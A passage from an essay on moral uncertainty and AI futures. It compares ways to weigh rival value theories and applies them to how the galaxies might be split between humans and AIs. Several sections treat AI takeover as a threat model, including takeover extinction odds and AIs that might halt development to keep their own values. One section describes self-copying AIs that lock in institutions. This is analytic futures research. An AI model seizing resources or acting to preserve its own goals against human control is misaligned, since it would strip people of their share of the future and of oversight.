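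In their example, one population has 4 people with a welfare of 50 each, and another has 16 people with a welfare of 25. The larger population has 200 more units of total welfare, but its average is 25 units lower. Someone who gives equal probability to total and average utilitarianism might calculate that the larger population is better by

½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5

But average utilitarianism determines only the order of the outcomes and the ratios between differences in their value. We could multiply all its values by a million without changing either. The larger population would then be worse by about 12.5 million units.

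The same thing happens with actions A and B. One scale makes the whole endowment worth 1 on both views. Another makes a single star system worth 1 on both, so the whole endowment is worth 10^22 on the linear view but only about 2 on the bounded view.

| Scale | Gain from A | Gain from B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole endowment is worth 1 on both views | ½ × 10^-11 + ½ × 0.1 ≈ 0.05 | ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 10^-14 ≈ 0.005 | A, by a factor of 10 |
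| One star system is worth 1 on both views | ½ × 10^11 + ½ × 0.2 ≈ 5 × 10^10 | ½ × 10^20 + ½ × 2 × 10^-14 ≈ 5 × 10^19 | B, by a factor of 10^9 |

If the two views are scaled to assign the same value to the whole endowment, A is better unless the linear view's probability is above 91%. If they are scaled to assign the same value to one star system, B is better unless that probability is below about 2 in 10^21. The choice of scale can therefore matter far more than how confident someone is in either view.

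There are arguments for both scales. Equating the whole endowment gives each view the same difference in value between extinction and the best future, so neither gets extra influence from having larger numbers. Equating one star system resembles a method that Greaves and Ord discuss, which matches theories on cases where they seem to assign the same amount of value. For example, two theories might assign the same value to improving an existing person's life and differ only on whether future people count too. But it isn't obvious that the linear and bounded views assign the same value to one star. Someone who holds the bounded view could say that good lives around a single star are worth half of everything, which is an enormous amount.

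MacAskill and Assadi list several other scales, such as one that equates the worst possible outcomes, and note that philosophers have reached no consensus. They find that on all of these scales, the best future is worth no more on the bounded view than on the linear one. On our scale for the whole endowment, it is worth the same on both views.

Greaves and Ord show that views like total utilitarianism tend to determine the result when populations are large enough, even for someone who considers those views unlikely, because the value at stake on them keeps growing with the population, while on many rival views it doesn't. Some readers may see this as a reason to reject the method, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with them.

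The method also has trouble with even more extreme views. Suppose that on one theory the best use of resources is a thousand times as good as ordinary uses, and on another it is a hundred thousand times as good. If ordinary uses have the same value on both, the more extreme theory has more influence unless we think it at least a hundred times less likely. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that we know enough to be so much more confident in the milder theory. The same reasoning applies to theories with a ratio of ten billion or any larger number, so the expected value of the best use may have no finite limit.

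### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and developed it with Ord. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest a voting rule in which the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small minority can then affect the outcome, so the majority has a reason to bargain with it. In reality, the option with the most votes wins, so there is no risk of carrying out an option that almost nobody supports. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can assume that they don't.

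For example, suppose 50 delegates hold the linear view and 50 hold the bounded view. A compromise, action C, achieves 80% of the effect of each of the other two actions. It moves 8 points from extinction to survival with two galaxies, and 0.8 points from survival with two galaxies to full control.

If the delegates all vote for their favourite, they expect an even chance of A or B. The linear delegates value this lottery at 0.005, half the gain from B, and value C at 0.008. The bounded delegates value the lottery at 0.05 and C at 0.08. Both groups prefer C, so they agree to vote for it.

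If we maximized expected choiceworthiness, we would reject the compromise, C, on either of our scales. When the whole endowment is worth 1 on both views, C gains about 0.044 and A gains 0.05. When one star is worth 1 on both, C gains 4 × 10^19 and B gains 5 × 10^19. We would choose C only if the stakes on the two views were within a factor of four of each other. Newberry and Ord make the general point that this method tends to favour the extremes over compromises like this one.

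The parliament doesn't need a common scale of value, and a view can't gain delegates by assigning enormous value to something. Its delegates can only use their influence where they have most to gain. If the parliament considers many decisions together, the linear delegates could give way on choices that affect only whether humanity survives with a small share, in return for support on choices that affect who gets most of the galaxies.

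Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019) replaces the debate with the *Nash bargaining solution*, a formula from economics. For each option, we calculate how much better it is on each view than the result of failing to agree. We then raise each gain to the power of that view's probability, multiply the results, and choose the option with the highest product.

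If failing to agree on A, B or C means doing nothing, and each view's gains are measured as a fraction of its gain from its favourite action, the product for C is √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8. For A it is √(10^-9 × 1), or about 0.00003, and for B it is smaller still. Multiplying all the values on one view by a million would multiply every product by the same factor, so C's would still be the largest.

The formula has its own problems. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and different assumptions about this can give different results. Suppose A and B are the only options, and we assume that failing to agree would give each view the option it ranks lower. The solution is then to choose between A and B at random, with odds equal to the views' probabilities. The odds would be the same even if the choice were trivial on one view and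 the most important in history on the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut.

Newberry and Ord also admit a serious weakness in the parliament. It can rank a first option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, as real electorates can. If it takes decisions one at a time, it may also make a series of choices that is worse on every view than another series. It could avoid this by considering every decision of a lifetime at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

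### Trading across possible universes

In 2014, the computer engineer Wei Dai applied this kind of bargaining to the size of the universe. Suppose the delegates meet before anyone knows how many resources humanity can reach. They think the universe is equally likely to be like ours or a trillion times larger. The linear delegates offer to give up all 50 of their seats if the universe turns out to be like ours, in exchange for 25 extra seats if it is larger.

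The linear delegates should want this trade, even though they give up two seats for each one they receive, because on their view a seat in the larger universe controls a trillion times as much value. The bounded delegates gain too, because two galaxies are nearly as good as they can hope for in either universe, and they receive twice as many seats as they give up.

We then discover that we live in the smaller universe. If we should honour the deal, we should use only the bounded view to choose between A and B. On that view, A is better, and the loss of nearly all the galaxies hardly matters. Dai treats our universe as the smaller one because people once thought it might support far more computation than it can, perhaps an unlimited amount.

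The most obvious objection is that nobody made this deal. The argument depends on the principle that we should follow the policy we would have chosen before learning which universe we live in, even if it no longer serves our aims. This principle is controversial, and Dai still cared about the waste in our universe after working through the argument. But refusing all trades between moral views can lead people to choose options that are worse on every view they take seriously.

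The bounded delegates might not have been able to keep their side of the deal either. In the larger universe, people would have had to work much harder for the far future than they otherwise would, and someone who sacrifices too much for a cause may become less useful to it. If people couldn't have sustained that effort, the linear delegates would have had no reason to make the deal.

We also aren't certain that our universe is the smaller one, since dark energy might weaken enough to bring many more galaxies within reach. A deal between the delegates would give the linear view extra seats if that happened, so that view would keep a strong influence over any choice that matters mainly if the endowment is far larger.

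Dai returned to the subject in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), accepting that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. He suggests looking for sources of value larger than the lives our universe can support. For example, our universe might be a simulation running in a much richer one, and our descendants might find a way to influence or even enter it. They could use some of their resources to find out whether this is possible.

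This suggestion makes the linear value of a small share harder to estimate. If two galaxies provided enough computing power to answer the question and act on the answer, humans who kept them could still reach most of what matters on the linear view. AIs that held the other galaxies could do the same, perhaps sooner and for worse ends. Dai warns that such a project would involve long chains of philosophical reasoning with no experiments to check them, so a single mistake could waste more value than our whole universe contains.

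## What the comparison implies for decisions

People who make decisions about AI or pandemics will rarely work through calculations like these. Bostrom's much simpler rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, is that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. To follow the rule, you need to know which futures are catastrophes and how your options change their probability, but not how good the other futures are.

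### When Maxipok works

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that Maxipok depends on *Dichotomy*, the claim that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can lead to anything in between. If this is true, and if futures within each group differ only slightly, the only way to make a large difference is to make the high-value group more likely.

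Dichotomy might hold if humanity were sure to end up with either nearly all the galaxies or nearly none. But several groups could divide the galaxies and use them in very different ways. On the linear view, the value of the future could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how much each group held. This holds even if the best use of resources is thousands of times as good as any other, because some groups might choose the best use while others didn't.

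For example, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and will hold 40% of the endowment if it does. AIs will hold the rest and produce nothing of value. A treaty that raised humanity's share to 50% would gain 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the endowment in expectation. Removing the 10% risk of extinction would gain 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. But someone who follows Maxipok, and counts only losses above 90% as existential catastrophes, would see no benefit in the treaty.

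MacAskill and Assadi call the gain from a lower chance of catastrophe *existential impact*, and the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs *trajectory impact*. These are the two terms of the formula we applied to the shelters. Removing the risk has only existential impact, and the treaty has only trajectory impact.

Following Maxipok can also do harm, as in an example they call *Strong World Government*. New bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1% chance that this happens within the century. Governments could reduce the chance to zero by forming a strong world government. But this would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If survival without a world government is worth 1, the expected values are

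Without the world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

With the world government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The existential impact is a gain of 0.01 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 0.05. Forming the world government therefore causes a net loss of 0.04, but someone who follows Maxipok would form it anyway, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

The result depends on how long the risk lasts. If it stayed at 1% per century, humanity would have only a 94% chance of surviving for six centuries without a world government, so forming one would be better. A world government would also save an expected 80 million of the people now alive, which could be enough to justify forming one on a person-affecting view.

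A rule of thumb can be useful despite a few exceptions, so MacAskill and Assadi ask whether Maxipok works in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future. It would work well enough if, say, every action that achieved 90% of the greatest possible gain also achieved 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. They conclude that it doesn't, because many actions could do a great deal of good through trajectory impact alone.

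### Whether good civilizations converge

Bostrom defends Dichotomy by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90% of it. They compare this to gravity, where an object passing a planet either escapes or gets pulled in.

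One reply uses the example of an immortal dictator who rules the whole world. No rival could force the dictator to change course, so society would develop however the dictator wanted. The dictator might discover what is morally best and not care.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a longer case against expecting moral views to converge in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People with very different moral views agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them and has to decide what to do next. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

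The analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same destination. An objective moral truth might, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that most people would find it strange or even alien, and that many would refuse to act on it. Without such a truth, there is even less reason to expect convergence. Two people could both decide to create as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which possible experiences are the happiest. Each might then consider the other's ideal future nearly worthless.

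Greater wealth may not help much either. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year. MacAskill used to think that if humanity survives, the future would achieve less than 1% of its possible value in expectation. After studying the arguments about convergence and trade, he now puts the figure at 5–10%.

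Even complete convergence among humans would not establish Dichotomy, because humanity would use its resources better but would not gain a larger share of the total. If humanity held 30% of the galaxies, it would approach 30% of the possible value, unless whoever held the other 70% also converged.

### Extinction, share and use

MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on *grand challenges*, which are events where our decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If humanity would otherwise have used the whole endowment well, a decision that lost 20 million galaxies would qualify, even though humanity would keep 99.9% of the endowment.

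A person who accepts this has to choose between preventing extinction, raising humanity's share and improving how the galaxies' owners use them. To compare these aims, we can reuse the earlier probabilities of 5.5% for extinction, 16.5% for survival with two galaxies and 78% for human control of everything, but set q(human) to 0.1, the top of MacAskill's range. We still assume that AIs that take over produce nothing of value, except where the table shows a different value.

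| Change | Gain on the linear view | Gain on the bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive every takeover, with two galaxies | 5.5 × 10^-13 | 0.055 |
| No takeovers happen, and humans control everything | 0.022 | 0.055 |
| Humans use their resources twice as well | 0.078 | 8 × 10^-13 |
| AIs that take over achieve a q of 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.055 |

On the linear view, doubling how well humans use their resources is worth three and a half times as much as preventing every takeover. On the bounded view, it is worth almost nothing, because humans who use two galaxies badly already achieve nearly the maximum value. The other three changes are equally good on that view, since each rules out a takeover that leaves the universe with nothing of value.

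The table shows how much is at stake, but not how hard these changes would be to make. On the linear view, preventing a tenth of all takeovers would be worth as much as raising q(human) from 0.1 to 0.103, but nobody knows which would take more work.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar comparison and conclude that *flourishing*, or how good the future is if we survive, is a larger problem than survival. In one of their illustrations, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the possible value, so the expected value is 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 0.1, while guaranteeing that humanity achieves all the possible value if it survives would raise it to 0.8.

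Forethought's essay gives a rough calculation against seeking as much power as you can, even if the best future is a narrow target and nobody else shares your exact values. If people's values never converge, someone with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold in a lifetime, but the future would gain only about a millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. If values do converge, the future is worth far more, and a lifetime of work might raise humanity's chance of survival by more than one part in 100,000. With flourishing at 10%, this alone gains more than a millionth, without seeking more power.

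In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that on typical worldviews your plans shouldn't change much if you come to think that an AI takeover has a 10% chance of causing extinction instead of a 90% chance. Humans would lose power in either case, and the galaxies would probably go to much worse uses. He is right for someone who holds the linear view and is deciding how hard to work against takeovers, since a takeover loses practically the same amount of value whether or not humans keep two galaxies.

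Someone with the bounded view should disagree, because for them preventing a takeover is nine times as valuable if 90% of takeovers kill everyone as it is if 10% do.

People who care mostly about those now alive may also need to know how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. In one of Bostrom's cases, superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average. The calculations here assume that survivors of a takeover would also get the extra years. If 90% of takeovers killed everyone, building superintelligence immediately would lengthen the average life only if the chance of a takeover was below 37%. If 10% of takeovers killed everyone, it would lengthen the average life even if a takeover was certain.

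Plans that help only during a takeover, such as building shelters or trying to make an AI care slightly about humans, save more lives if takeovers would otherwise usually kill everyone.

### How long to wait

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that most debates about how quickly to build advanced AI use the wrong timescale. They consider years or decades, but his thousand-year wait would lose only one part in 5 million of the endowment. On the linear view, the wait is worthwhile if it raises humanity's chance of keeping everything by more than about 0.00002 percentage points.

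The main danger is that something else destroys humanity during the pause. At a risk of only 0.1% per century, a thousand-year pause would reduce the expected value by about 1%, or 50,000 times the loss from the lost galaxies. At 20% per century, humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving the pause.

Nesov answers that humanity itself creates almost all of the risks it faces over such periods, and that a world able to stop everyone from building superintelligence for centuries could probably control those other risks too. Anyone who opposes a pause because of them therefore has to assume a world that can maintain the pause but can't prevent, say, an engineered plague. This is a good reply about plagues, since preventing them and maintaining a pause both require close supervision of dangerous research, but it is less convincing about war between the countries that enforce the pause.

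Enforcing a pause might also do lasting damage. If a pause required something like the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, which makes the future 5% less valuable, the pause would have to raise humanity's chance of controlling the endowment from 78% to more than 82% to be worthwhile.

Nesov thinks AIs might impose a pause themselves. The first AIs with human-level abilities would have reason to fear a superintelligence that didn't share their aims, and some might become influential enough to stop its development. One commenter finds this unlikely because they see no reason to expect AIs to be as attached to their current values as many humans are. Such a pause could also come too late to protect humanity's share, since Nesov expects people to be handing control to AIs by then.

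Nearly everyone now alive would die during a long pause and so miss the 1,400 years of life that a successful superintelligence gives them in Bostrom's model. Nesov has little patience with people who would risk humanity's whole future to save the present generation. He points out that they could try *cryonics*, freezing a body or brain after death in the hope that later technology can restore the person. Because so few people sign up for it, he doubts that many of those who favor the risk take the argument for it seriously.

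One commenter does not want cryonics because a restored brain might be only a copy of the person, without the same first-person experience, and because the storage might fail during upheaval. Nesov replied that the storage vessels lose only about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day, so staff need to refill them every few days or perhaps every couple of weeks. He also thinks a superintelligence could work out a person's mind from even a badly damaged brain.

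But cryonics would have to be very reliable to make up for a long pause. Christiano estimates an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover. If each person faced that risk of death from superintelligence arriving now, and survivors lived another 1,400 years, people would live about 1,250 more years on average. Someone who instead lived 40 more years and was then frozen until the pause ended would need an 86% chance of revival to expect as much. A person can reasonably doubt that cryonics is this likely to work and still want superintelligence for the sake of a longer life.

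Short pauses cause less conflict between present and future people. Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths in ten years is about 12% of everyone alive, so a ten-year pause would save more present lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of dying in a takeover by more than about 12 percentage points. On the linear view, the same pause would lose one part in 500 million of the endowment, so a pause that was good for present people would almost certainly be good for the long-term future too. But a pause could easily lower the risk by only one point, which would make it worthwhile on the linear view while leaving present people worse off.

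### Dividing the galaxies by agreement

Humans and AIs may be able to share the galaxies if they want different things from them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people want something like Common-sense utopia, while a minority wants the greatest possible total happiness. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had every other galaxy, both groups would get almost everything they want.

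Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, propose a similar bargain between humans and *super-beneficiaries*, digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. A total utilitarian would prefer to give these minds everything, but would consider giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01% about 99.99% as good. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find this division over 90% as good as having everything themselves, because it would still make them astronomically rich.

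In our terms, 0.01% of the endowment is two million galaxies. Its value is almost 1 on the bounded view and 0.82 on the logarithmic view, the latter a little below Shulman and Bostrom's figure. But it is only 0.01 on the square-root view and 0.0001 on the linear view.

If both sides have linear aims and no single use of a galaxy serves both, whatever one side gains, the other loses. An agreement might still prevent a destructive war, but it can't give both sides most of what they want.

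In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler examines how incentives change when people expect a huge increase in resources. He calls the outcomes he hopes for "Paretotopian", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that benefits some people and harms nobody. He starts with two parties that each own half of everything. If the total grows by half, one party can take 90% of it only by making the other much poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, both will be far richer even if one takes 90%.

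We can calculate how tempting it is for a party to try for 90% of the future's resources instead of accepting half. The table assumes that a party that tries and fails keeps only what it owns today. If value is logarithmic, each doubling of a party's resources is equally good for it.

| Situation | Gain from half of the total | Gain from 90% of the total | Greatest risk of failure worth taking to get 90% |
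|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows by half, logarithmic value | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Total grows a thousandfold, logarithmic value | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8% |
| Total grows a thousandfold, linear value | 499.5 | 899.5 | 44% |

With logarithmic value and a thousandfold increase, half of the total is 92% as good as nine-tenths of it, so trying for nine-tenths instead of accepting half is a mistake if the risk of failure is above about 8%. A party with linear aims would accept a risk more than five times as high. If failure could also destroy what a party already has, as a major war might, the acceptable risk would be lower in every row.

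Drexler's later essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, mentions some motives that abundance doesn't remove. Competition for status would continue, although even the losers could live very well. A desire for power over others is a more serious problem. The argument also assumes that each party can fight back. An AI that had already taken over wouldn't risk meeting resistance, so any agreement with it would depend on its goodwill.

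Groups with linear aims can sometimes still reach a good compromise. If one group values only pleasure and another only wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise, and use the same resources to satisfy both groups. Groups with similar values may find compromise harder. Two groups that both value worship but believe in different gods may not be able to share a temple, although each could easily make a deal with environmentalists. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most linear views to imply very specific and different best uses of matter, so their holders would gain little from compromise.

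One rough guess is that if one person in a thousand cares about doing good, such people might be one in a hundred among those whose wants never level off. By trading with people whose wants are more limited, they could end up with 1% of the galaxies instead of 0.1%. The remaining 99% might still go to shrines or private collections.

Bargaining can also do harm if some parties make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value if suffering matters much more than happiness. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and so might lose resources to people who make them.

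Both sides then have to keep the agreement. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly and would soon outnumber humans. If everyone had an equal vote and an equal right to a basic income, the digital minds could vote to change the division, and the income would fall below what a human needs to survive.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the agreement and would design their successors to do the same. They recognize that engineering someone's consent in advance may be wrong, but point out that a programmer who builds a mind has to give it some preferences. Limits on copying may be easier to defend. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste in a machine, we would probably limit how many children people could have, or require parents to set aside money for them first.

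### Whether an early division would last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, also by MacAskill, responds to the view that we can't predictably improve the future we get if we survive. On that view, the effects of treaties, dictatorships and even world wars fade with time, so we should focus on preventing extinction.

MacAskill and Assadi note that this view wouldn't support Maxipok either. It would support maximizing the chance that some civilization of human origin survives, including one made up only of AIs that had killed everyone. Preventing AI takeover would then no longer be a priority.

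They think this century could instead bring *lock-in*, a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Human institutions change as people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI assigned to enforce a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places, and use them to check that its goals had not changed. According to *AGI and lock-in*, institutions run by such AIs could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

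Distance could also make a division of the galaxies permanent. Attackers have to cross light years and hit a precise target, while defenders can surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers want. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owner could keep it against a far richer enemy.

This would be good and bad for a humanity with a small share. People who defended their own two million galaxies wouldn't need the AIs' goodwill to keep them, but they could never win back the rest. If AIs defended the galaxies for them, they would still depend on the AIs' goodwill.

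The decisive events could happen long before anyone reaches another star. A dictator who took power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then develop AI that made the regime permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company that seized the Solar System's resources could have a billion times the energy Earth gets from the Sun, and could then outgrow and dominate everyone else without a war.

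MacAskill says in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* that he isn't very confident that such events will occur in our lifetimes, but he thinks they are likely enough to make steering them very valuable. One option is to settle the division of resources early. Before people become extremely rich, many would give up distant galaxies for comfort and security at home. Once they have these things, their remaining wants may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy.

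But an early agreement would also make permanent whatever people now misunderstand about ethics or digital minds. MacAskill and Assadi therefore suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and laws that expire unless governments renew them. At three galaxies a year, a fifty-year ban on settlement would lose about 150 of the 20 billion galaxies. The ban would have to cover everyone able to launch probes, because a single group that broke it could claim most of the galaxies before anyone else started.
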